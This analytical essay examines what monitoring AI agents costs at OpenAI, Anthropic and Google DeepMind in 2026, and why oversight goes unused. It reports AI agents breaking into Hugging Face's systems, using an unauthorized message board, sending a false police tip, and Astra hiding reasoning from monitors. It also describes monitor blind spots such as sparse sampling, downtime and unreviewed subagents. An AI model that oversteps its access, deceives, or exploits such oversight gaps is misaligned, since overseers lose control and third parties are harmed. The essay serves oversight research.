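The monitors run asynchronously, so training doesn't normally wait for them. When a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI keeps the example and leaves its reward unchanged so that the model doesn't learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor. This also means that slow investigations don't hold up training.

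### Stopping a job, November 2026

A monitor is useful only if someone can act on its alerts. On 9 November, OpenAI's *Control Room* announced a system of the same name for stopping work in the company's research clusters. Every research job that uses a model gets an identifier. Each time the job requests output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a person or monitor has stopped the job, Control Room refuses the request. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that jobs involving agents also need an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.

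Looking up a permission takes almost no compute compared with running a neural network. But there are so many requests that OpenAI caches recent permissions, so a job can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after an order to stop. OpenAI hopes to reduce this delay to zero. Lost work is potentially a bigger drawback, because Control Room blocks all research inference if it fails, and a false alarm can stop a legitimate job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has stopped jobs this way or how many of those stops were false alarms.

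Control Room covers only research. The models OpenAI serves to customers run on more centralized infrastructure, and OpenAI already had ways to shut them down. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described monitoring as one of several safeguards, along with alignment, isolated environments and systems that block harmful actions. Monitoring overhead is therefore only part of what OpenAI spends on safety.

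The August estimate of 20% still seems to be the latest overhead figure. Neither NDTV Profit nor Diario TI reports a new one in its account of the October system, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, discusses monitoring in training and internal use without giving one. It does report that OpenAI gives "considerable compute" to auditing agents, which change a model's tasks and surroundings to look for misbehaviour too rare to show up in ordinary use. OpenAI also has models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, while a second model simulates their tools' responses. This work doesn't grow automatically with the number of users, and the 20% probably doesn't include it.

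### Anthropic

Anthropic's published overheads, 23.7% and later roughly 1%, are for classifiers that guard against misuse. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this method.

After each response, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Because the conversation is already in Claude's cache, the system doesn't have to process it again.

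Zhang and colleagues don't give the added compute as a percentage, but it can be estimated from token counts. If the instruction has 50 tokens, the assessment has 60, and writing a token takes three times as much compute as reading one, the assessment adds 50 + 180 = 230 units of compute. The average Claude.ai exchange uses about 21,100 units, so the overhead is 1.1%. A separate monitor as large as Claude would add about 94%. The overhead is higher for agents that work in short steps. If each step adds 500 tokens for Claude to read and 300 for it to write, the same assessment after every step adds about 16%.

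On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude harmful conversations that both missed. Some of the apparent false positives may be correct, because self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

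The method has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it is better suited to sorting cases for further review than to automatic blocking. It is also a weaker check on Claude's own behaviour, because a model that intended to mislead its developers would have little reason to report itself.

Anthropic relies on automated review of finished transcripts to monitor its own staff's use of Claude. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) summarizes the company's August 2026 risk report, which describes its monitoring as of 15 July. The monitors are weaker than the models they oversee, which should limit the compute they use. Another monitor searches training data for signs that a model has exploited flaws in its rewards. Anthropic writes that most high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but it doesn't give a percentage.

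For some traffic, Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample. At that rate, a monitor that used as much compute as the activity it examined would add 0.2% to the compute used for that traffic, whereas reading everything would add 100%. But a single bad transcript has a 99.8% chance of going unread, and an incident spread across 100 transcripts, each sampled independently, would have an 82% chance of having no transcript in the sample. The traffic reviewed this way included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems.

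Delay is another problem. In October, METR reviewed the risk report and found reduced coverage in some areas and human review that ran days behind. It agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards. Diario TI also cites a report that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that the company took 72 days to discover it.

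### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published a plan for overseeing its internal agents in June 2026. The plan treats agents as possible insider threats, like employees who could misuse their access. It proposes measuring how much activity a monitoring system covers, how well it detects problems and how quickly people respond. If developers published these measurements along with the compute their systems use, the systems would be much easier to compare.

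According to Diario TI, a prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after they had finished, and Google DeepMind based a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent on it. Most of the flagged events seemed to come from misunderstandings or overeagerness to complete a task, with no sign of hostile intent. Without the total number of tasks, we can't calculate what share the prototype reviewed. Google DeepMind hasn't specified which parts of the plan are in use, and Diario TI found no published outside review like METR's reviews of the other two companies.

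The company's compute figures for its Gemini probes and cascade come from tests of misuse detection, not from a deployed service.

### Firms that deploy agents

A company that uses another developer's agents gets some monitoring without paying for it separately. OpenAI runs a version of its monitoring system on customers' tool use when the model has reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The system can pause a conversation and prompt the user to review it, and large customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. It doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, and it covers only part of the API traffic to these models. OpenAI also honours agreements not to retain some customers' data, which can leave the monitor with less context.

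The customer therefore has to provide the people who respond, and may want a monitor of its own for the activity that OpenAI's doesn't cover. Suppose a firm runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, each with a transcript of 100,000 tokens. Reading every transcript once at GPT-5.4-mini's May 2026 price would cost $750 a day. If the monitor flagged 1% of harmless tasks and each flag took ten minutes to check, staff would spend about 17 hours a day on false alarms. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $830, slightly more than the monitor. (The number of tasks, the flag rate and the staff costs are invented.)

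A firm can keep its data in-house by running an open-weight monitor such as gpt-oss-safeguard on its own chips, but this doesn't by itself reduce the time staff spend on false alarms.

### What the disclosed figures cover

The table lists the main disclosures, including systems for which the developer has given no overhead.

| Developer | Date | Activity covered | Overhead | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
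| OpenAI | October 2025 | Safety Reasoner in some product launches | Up to 16% | "Total compute", not defined |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | More than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, by its own account | No figure known | |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Training and evaluations with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and all tool use by Astra | Roughly 20% | Inference compute being monitored |
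| OpenAI | October 2026 | Four-layer system, including all internal Codex traffic and some external use | No newer figure known | |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | First Constitutional Classifiers, on a sample of Claude.ai traffic | 23.7% | Price of running the guarded model |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Classifiers with a probe | Roughly 1%, estimated | Compute used to run Claude Opus 4.0 |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Internal use, with some traffic sampled at 0.2% | No figure known | |
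| Anthropic | October 2026 | Self-assessment after Claude's responses | No figure known | |
| Google DeepMind | June 2026 | About a million coding-agent tasks, in a prototype | No figure known | |

The most important missing number is the share of its total compute that each company monitors. OpenAI also hasn't said how the 20% divides among the probes, the reviewer and the investigators, or how much it varies across kinds of work.

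A change in the overhead would be hard to interpret without knowing what share of traffic is monitored. If OpenAI added probes to a large volume of ordinary chat and sent few cases to the reviewer, its average overhead on monitored traffic would fall well below 20%, even though it would be using more compute on oversight in total.

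## Does the overhead shrink as computing gets cheaper?

Cheaper computing cuts the cost of running a monitor, but it also cuts the cost of running the model being overseen. Suppose an agent's run costs $1.00 and monitoring it costs $0.20. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If both costs fall accordingly, after a year the run costs $0.67 and the monitoring $0.13. The developer pays less per run, but the overhead is still 20%.

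### What changes the ratio

For a monitor that reads a model's output,

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{\text{monitor's cost per token} \times \text{tokens read}}{\text{model's cost per token} \times \text{tokens written}}$$

Here the monitor's cost per token includes any reasoning it writes, and the model's cost per token includes its own reading.

| Term | Falls when | Rises when |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's cost per token | A smaller model becomes good enough for the job | The job needs a stronger monitor or longer reasoning |
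| Tokens read | A probe screens out harmless cases | The monitor rereads earlier steps |
| Model's cost per token | The developer switches to a smaller model or caches more | The developer switches to a larger model |
| Tokens written | The model reasons briefly | The model works for longer |

The number of tokens a monitor reads usually rises with the number the model writes. If the model writes twice as much and the monitor reads all of it once, the relative overhead doesn't change.

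Better hardware and software may speed up a model's reading and writing by different amounts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from November 2026 that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore handled about 1.8 times as much agent work. A monitor that mostly reads depends more on arithmetic speed than an agent that writes, so its efficiency may have improved less. If its efficiency didn't improve at all, a 20% overhead would have risen to 35%. The real effect was probably smaller, because agents read a lot too.

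### The price of a fixed level of ability

The best reason to expect the overhead to fall is that some monitoring jobs don't get harder as agents improve. Noticing that an agent has deleted a customer's files may take the same ability however clever the agent is. A developer could then pay less for that ability every year while still running the newest and most expensive models as agents.

Estimates of how fast the price of a given level of AI ability falls vary widely. Using data up to early 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached each of several benchmark scores. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50, but the data left out reasoning models, which write many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included them and found that the price of running a whole benchmark fell by a factor of 5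 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the slowest price decline. It compares list prices with a capability score built from 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, but it didn't fall between January and July 2026. This index covers the whole market, while the other studies follow only the cheapest model at each capability level. Their estimates are more relevant here because a developer can choose the cheapest adequate monitor, although even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than those studies report.

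Suppose the developer in the first example upgrades to a better agent each year but still pays $1.00 per run, while the monitor's ability stays the same. A constant price for the agent is realistic, because Zhu finds that new models usually cost about as much per token as the models they surpass. If the monitor's price falls by a factor of 5 a year, monitoring costs $0.008 per run after two years, an overhead of 0.8%. If it falls by a factor of 1.7 a year, monitoring costs about $0.07, an overhead of 7%. If the developer didn't upgrade the agent, the agent's price would fall too, and the overhead would stay near 20%.

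Some of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips and smaller profit margins, which don't reduce the computation a monitor needs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone lower the price by a factor of about 3 a year. At that rate, a 20% compute overhead would fall to 2.2% in two years if the agent's own compute stayed constant.

The overhead could fall further if the agent becomes more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark grew 3 to 18 times a year. If the agent's cost tripled each year, the $1.00 run would cost $9.00 after two years, and a monitor that still cost $0.008 would add less than 0.1%. But part of that rise comes from longer reasoning. If the agent costs nine times as much only because it writes nine times as many tokens, a monitor that reads them all also costs nine times as much, and the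 overhead stays at 0.8%.

Monitors may not get cheaper this quickly, for two reasons. First, prices have fallen much more slowly at the low end of the market, where many monitors are. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. Second, benchmark scores may exaggerate how much cheap models have improved, because a small model trained on the test questions can score higher without being any better at monitoring. Zhu found signs that six benchmarks might have leaked into models' training data. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models but greatly reduced the estimated fall in price under two of three statistical methods.

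### Do stronger models need stronger monitors?

A monitor of fixed ability falls further behind each time the developer upgrades the agent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how much this gap matters. They had up to 14 language models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o, play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They then gave each model separate Elo ratings, as in chess, for the two roles. The difference between two ratings predicts the result:

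$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

The overseer wins half its games when the ratings are equal and about 9% when it is rated 400 points lower. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

| Game | The overseer's task | As models get stronger | Estimated success with a 400-point general gap |
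|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players try to identify a hidden enemy among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters | Only the judge improves | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to contain an AI in a simulated company | Only the monitor improves | 9.4% |

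The figure for Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success generally fell as the gap grew.

These estimates already assume the best arrangement of what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer beats an opponent of its own strength ten times out of eleven, and each point of general rating adds one point to a model's rating both as overseer and as opponent. Crossing a 400-point gap in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 58% of the time, but four steps of 100 points only 52%.

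A chain like this could raise the overhead even if the developer completes the early steps before deployment. In the two-step version, the monitor is 200 points weaker than the agent instead of 400, so it probably takes more compute to run. If the gap has to be very small, the monitor will use nearly as much compute per token as the agent.

The monitor may not need to be nearly as large as the model it oversees. Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B had almost the same general rating, 1192 and 1187, although Qwen2 has eight times as many parameters. A weaker monitor can also make up some of the difference by reasoning for longer, though it then uses more compute for each token it checks.

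The results are only a rough guide to real monitoring. The models' general ratings spanned just 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The games are also much simpler than real oversight. In Backdoor Code, stronger models produced working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models, so a developer might not need a stronger reviewer for that task after every upgrade.

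### How far behind can a monitor be?

If the monitor has to keep up with the agent at a distance, the overhead settles at a constant level. Suppose that the price of a fixed ability falls by a factor of g each year, that the best model always costs the same, and that a monitor as capable as the agent would add 100%. A monitor as capable as the best model of L years ago then adds

$$\text{overhead} = g^{-L}$$

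| Monitor's ability matches the best model of | g = 10 | g = 5 | g = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Six months ago | 32% | 45% | 77% |
| One year ago | 10% | 20% | 59% |
| Two years ago | 1% | 4% | 35% |

The overhead falls over time only if the monitor can lag further behind the agent each year. If a developer replaces the monitor every year with a model that is one year behind the new agent, the percentage overhead stays the same.

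Researchers disagree about how quickly the newest AI capabilities become cheap. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes Toby Ord's argument that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make use of longer outputs, so each gain brings a lasting increase in inference costs. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. Even if Epoch AI is right, a monitor that needs the newest capabilities is expensive to run while they are new.

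### Longer runs and more activity

Agents are also taking on longer tasks. According to Redwood Research, the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles about every three months, even when spending on the AI is capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost. Longer tasks don't change the overhead of a monitor that reads each token once, because the agent's compute grows too. But if a monitor rereads the whole transcript every tenth step without a cache, doubling a run from 100 to 200 steps nearly doubles the overhead, from 55% to 105% for a monitor a tenth of the agent's size.

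A developer's total monitoring bill can grow while the overhead falls, because there is more activity to monitor. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that traffic through OpenAI's developer interface rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026. To monitor a constant share of that traffic without spending more, OpenAI would have needed the price of monitoring each token to fall by a factor of 2.5 in about half a year. This equals a factor of six or more a year, well above Zhu's estimate. Extending monitoring to activity that nobody checked before, as OpenAI did in August 2026, also adds to the bill.

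### The cost of using scarce chips

When chips are scarce, monitoring can have an opportunity cost beyond the price of the compute, because the developer can't use those chips for anything else.

Suppose a company has 120 units of compute, pays $1 for each, and can sell each for $2. With no monitoring, it earns $240 and makes a $120 profit. If it monitors everything at a 20% overhead, it uses 20 units for monitoring and sells the other 100 for $200, which leaves an $80 profit. Monitoring has cost it $40, twice what it paid for those 20 units. If the company could easily buy more chips, it would sell all 120 units and buy another 24 for $24 to monitor them. The overhead is 20% in both cases, so the percentage doesn't show how much the company gives up.

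Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that developers are short of chips. OpenAI shut down its video app Sora partly to free compute for coding and business products, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company had to choose which projects to shelve for lack of compute. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who thinks AI companies could earn more revenue with more compute.

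Research teams compete for chips too. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Google cut compute for a team led by the prominent researcher Noam Shazeer in favour of another project. Shazeer left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. OpenAI's 20% overhead applied largely to training and evaluations, so it may have slowed research rather than reduced sales.

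Rents for existing chips have risen even though new chips offer more performance per dollar. The hourly price of an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose by 60% in a year, according to the Hindustan Times article. In 2026 up to October, rents rose by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Running the same monitor on the same hardware therefore became more expensive for developers that rent their chips.

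Developers that own their chips or rent them under an old contract still bear this cost. In early 2026, the rent for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. A developer that had locked in the lower price and used 1,000 of these chips for monitoring would still pay $2,750 an hour. But if it could rent them out at the new price, it would give up $4,080 an hour by using them for monitoring. The shortage may last, since the research firm TrendForce expects memory chips to remain in tight supply through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

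How much other work a monitor displaces also depends on when it runs. In March 2026, Anthropic temporarily doubled its usage allowances during off-peak hours to spread demand more evenly, which suggests that it had spare capacity then. Reviewing finished transcripts in those hours displaces little other work, but a monitor that has to approve an agent's actions as they happen needs the most compute when customer demand is highest.

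## When an oversight method goes unused, is the reason its cost?

Scarce chips give a developer a reason to leave some activity unmonitored, but some methods would go unused even if chips were plentiful. An unused method is usually in one of four situations:

- It doesn't work at any price.
- It works, but it needs more compute than the developer could get.
- It works and the developer could afford it, but chooses not to pay.
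- Something else holds it back, such as delay, false alarms, privacy, engineering work, or doubt that anyone needs it.

To help tell whether cost is the reason a method goes unused, one can ask whether the developer would use it if compute were free. One can also check whether use rises when the price falls or when the developer starts to see a greater risk.

| Situation | Used if compute were free? | Use rises when the price falls? | Use rises when the risk looks greater? |
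|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't work at any price | No | No | No |
| Needs more compute than exists | Yes | Only after a very large fall | Only on a small sample |
| Affordable, but the developer won't pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Held back by something else | No | No | Sometimes |

A rise in use after an incident (the last column) suggests that the method was workable and affordable, but it doesn't show why the developer hadn't used it before. The developer may have considered the method too expensive or seen no need for it, and an incident can change either view.

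Some safeguards, such as a few lines of instructions in a model's prompt, take almost no compute, so whether developers use them is evidence of what they would do if compute were free. If a developer leaves those out as well, compute is unlikely to be the main reason.

### How the situations overlap

Whether a method works depends on the developer's compute budget and on how many misses it can accept. Suppose that a monitor with a 10% compute overhead misses 20% of bad cases, and that doubling its compute halves the misses. A developer that can accept missing only 1% would need 20 times as much compute, an overhead of 200%. If that developer had a budget of 20%, it could truthfully report that the monitor doesn't work, while a developer with more chips would say that it works but takes a lot of compute.

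Other methods stop improving. In the earlier example of monitors with correlated errors, the share of bad cases they all miss couldn't fall below 8%, so no amount of compute would get that ensemble to 1%. A test at a single budget can't show whether a method will keep improving, so researchers have to measure how accuracy changes as compute increases.

An oversight method said to need "more compute than exists" usually needs that much only for full coverage. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, would need about 1,400 times the compute of an average Claude.ai exchange to describe every token in it. A company willing to add 20% to its compute could do this for one exchange in 7,000. That is too few for screening traffic, but the method could still be used to audit a model before release.

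Some obstacles that seem unrelated to compute, such as false alarms, are partly due to limited compute. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the think tank cep, Küsters writes that detecting misconduct in one agent's transcript is different from raising usable alerts across millions. If a million transcripts produce 1,000 false alerts, checking each for 30 minutes takes 500 hours of staff time. A second monitor that used more compute and cleared 95% of those alerts would cut the time to 25 hours. Free compute would solve much of this problem, though not all of it.

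### Anthropic's classifiers

The prototype of Constitutional Classifiers refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so it would not have been deployed even if compute were free. After Anthropic fixed that, the remaining obstacle was an estimated compute overhead of 23.7%.

In May 2025, Anthropic turned on classifiers of this kind for Claude Opus 4 without waiting for a version that needed less compute. It could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. On the same day, it released Claude Sonnet 4, which it considered less dangerous, without the classifiers. Anthropic seems to have decided where to use them based on perceived risk.

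The use of the classifiers on Opus 4 is weaker evidence of willingness to pay than it would be if they had added 23.7% to its price. Opus 4's list prices were five times those of the model used in that estimate, so the same classifiers would have added only about 5%. On Sonnet 4 they would have added the full 23.7%, so cost may have contributed to the decision to leave them off.

The later drop in compute overhead doesn't settle whether overhead keeps oversight methods from being used. In December 2025, Anthropic tested its probe-based system, with an estimated overhead of roughly 1%, on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 already had classifiers when it was released in September, before the new system was ready. The lower overhead freed chips for other work, but there is no clear sign that it led to classifiers on models that would otherwise have had none.

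Refusals are still a commercial problem even when oversight takes less compute. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in September partly because of complaints that they refused legitimate requests, though some of those refusals may have come from the models themselves rather than from separate safeguards. Around the same time, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it.

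### Why OpenAI's monitors were off

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were off during the evaluation in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The monitors were already running on many of OpenAI's frontier training runs and most of its internal coding. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and by 18 August it required monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluations of its more capable models. It could not have extended monitoring that far in four weeks if monitoring were infeasible or needed more compute than exists.

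The two main remaining explanations are that OpenAI had been unwilling to pay for wider coverage or that it hadn't recognized the gap. OpenAI's own account supports the second. It writes that it had concentrated on what it "considered the highest-risk workloads", where capable models have access to tools and sensitive systems, and it doesn't mention cost as a reason.

OpenAI also left out the safeguards that need almost no compute. It ran the evaluations without the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT. When it later tested the model with both, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI left these safeguards out because it wanted to measure what the models could do with fewer restrictions, so free compute wouldn't have changed its decision.

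That reason doesn't explain the missing monitors. A monitor that only reads an agent's transcript and alerts staff doesn't make the agent less capable, so OpenAI could have used one without distorting the measurement. A company has to rank its workloads by risk only if it doesn't plan to monitor them all, so cost probably influenced how much OpenAI monitored, even if a misjudgement of risk explains why it left out these evaluations.

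More monitoring might not have been enough, because staff had already received warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorized message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a separate cybersecurity tool raised an alert on 27 June, that responders traced it to the agents, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. Those changes require staff time and authority but very little compute.

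Anthropic has also had gaps in its monitoring that compute didn't cause. David Rein of METR tested part of the company's monitoring for three weeks in March 2026. He found that a software bug had left calls to subagents (agents started by other agents) unreviewed, Diario TI reports. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, points out that monitors have downtime like any other software and that people stop reading alerts when too many are false. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. During those hours, the developer has to stop all the work the monitor covers or let it continue unmonitored, and free compute wouldn't remove that choice.

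### Reasoning that Astra doesn't write down

GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case of a limit that spending more on the monitor can't remove. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what appears there. When researchers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. They found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little written reasoning.

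Suppose 30% of bad cases leave no evidence in anything the monitor reads. Its recall then can't exceed 70%, however much compute it uses. A longer analysis helps a monitor use the evidence it has, but can't recover reasoning that Astra never wrote down. OpenAI's monitors also read tool calls, which should still reveal a break-in. Tool calls are less helpful when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because its actions may look like a genuine failure.

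Part of the concern is how Astra computes its answers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model runs the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. This lets the model do more work per token, and some of its reasoning never appears in words. OpenAI says it limited the use of recurrent depth in Astra, so the technique may explain little of the decline.

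Lower monitorability also makes evidence about behaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, and it may be. But if the flags depended on what the models wrote in their reasoning, the number of flags would also halve if the monitor's recall fell from 90% to 45% and behaviour stayed the same. Tests that measure outcomes directly are better evidence of how the models behave.

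Giving the overseen model more compute could help more than using a larger monitor. A developer could run a smaller model that reasons at greater length, or keep using Sol for sensitive work, but would give up speed or some of Astra's ability (the "monitorability tax"). A developer willing to use a different model can therefore still oversee it through its chain of thought, but a larger monitor won't restore that oversight for Astra.

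OpenAI kept increasing its monitoring anyway. When it released Astra, it announced monitoring for all external use with tools, "with significant compute cost", although its October account describes gaps in API coverage. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings. It used more monitoring as the risk grew, while one of the monitors' main sources of evidence became less reliable, so high spending on a method is poor evidence of how well it works.

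### Sparse autoencoders, debate and ensembles

The compute that sparse autoencoders need doesn't explain why most monitoring systems don't use them. Running one on a single layer can add less compute than OpenAI's 20%, and a developer looking for harmful requests would do better with a linear probe even if the autoencoder added no compute at all. Rakuten uses a sparse autoencoder to find personal data, which suggests that companies will adopt the method where it performs better.

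This verdict applies only to known problems, because researchers need labelled examples to compare detectors. Nobody has shown how often an autoencoder on live traffic would reveal a problem that developers hadn't thought to look for. A larger or better-trained autoencoder might do so, and the main obstacle would then be the compute it needs rather than whether it works. But autoencoders fail to find most of the known features in artificial data, which suggests that better training methods matter more than additional chips.

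Whether cost keeps developers from using debate depends on when they would use it. No large service could afford to run a debate on every answer it gives users. Even if compute were free, developers might still run few full debates, because a single critique helped about as much as a full debate in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. They might choose a stronger judge instead.

Training with debate avoids adding compute each time the model is used, but a gain of about two percentage points on mathematics is too little evidence for using it on tasks where nobody can check the answers. The main obstacle seems to be uncertainty about whether the gain would extend to those tasks, so more experiments would help more than reducing the compute needed for inference.

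Ensembles of large monitors fall between these cases. If compute were free, some developers would use them, since an ensemble can be more consistent than one model. But extra models add little protection if they repeat the first ones' mistakes, so it can be sensible not to run a large ensemble. A developer could instead use the same compute to monitor activity that nobody currently checks.

### Why a small cost might still matter

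In a 2019 talk on AI alignment, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate and amplification, used the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by insisting on an aligned system. The tax is zero in the best case, and in the worst case nobody can build the aligned system at all, which corresponds to an oversight method that doesn't work however much a developer spends on it. Between those extremes, people can try to reduce the tax or persuade developers to accept it.

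Competition makes even a modest compute overhead harder to accept. A careful company may be able to afford monitoring but still lose customers, investors or researchers to a rival that skips it. Suppose two companies have the same chips and their progress depends only on compute. If monitoring adds 5% to the compute one company needs for all its work, that company takes about five weeks longer to do what its rival does in two years. If monitoring adds 20%, it takes nearly five months longer.

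The table gives one company's payoffs in an invented example. The rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival monitors | Rival doesn't monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Company monitors | 10 | 5 |
| Company doesn't monitor | 12 | 8 |

The company gains by not monitoring, whether its rival monitors (12 instead of 10) or not (8 instead of 5). The rival has the same incentive, so neither monitors and each ends up with 8, although each would have had 10 if both had monitored. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the wider question of slowing AI development.

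A rule for all companies can change the result. If a regulator fines any company 4 for not monitoring, the bottom row becomes 8 and 4, and monitoring is the better choice in both columns. If every company follows the rule, none is at a relative disadvantage, because each loses about the same share of its compute. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026, AI executives and researchers were asking governments and rivals to help impose restraint across the industry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions by individual companies.

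Damage to the company itself has the same effect as the fine. A developer whose agents break into other firms' systems faces legal claims, lost work and a damaged reputation. Joshua Saxe, also quoted in thezvi, described OpenAI's pause as self-interested for this reason. The newsletter's author replies that OpenAI had long taken less care than its own interest required. Self-interest is also a weak motive for preventing harm that falls mostly on other people, and the competition argument is most convincing for that kind of harm.

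OpenAI's 20% shows that competition doesn't always stop a company from accepting such an expense. No common rule required it, and OpenAI was preparing to go public and didn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, according to The Next Web. But the decision followed an embarrassing incident, and OpenAI may not stick to it. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, calls the 20% "a substantial compute tax" and suspects that the market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had already been public. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but said its strength and duration would depend partly on market pressure.

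Cost can also be an excuse. A company that blames competition for its limited monitoring may have put other work first, or never looked for gaps. Outsiders can check whether it uses safeguards that need little compute, such as clear authority to stop a run. If those are missing too, competition over compute doesn't fully explain the limited monitoring.

### The split of August 2026

In August 2026 the two leading developers gave different public answers on whether they needed to slow down. On 14 August Anthropic said it wouldn't have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training, expanded monitoring, and a hold on its largest planned run. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious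 company in public.

OpenAI slowed down alone, while its closest rival was saying that it had no need to. Under the simplest version of the competition argument, neither company would have done that. A difference in perceived risk explains the companies' choices better than a difference in cost. OpenAI had just traced a serious break-in to its own agents, and it couldn't rule out that Astra had dangerous cybersecurity capabilities.

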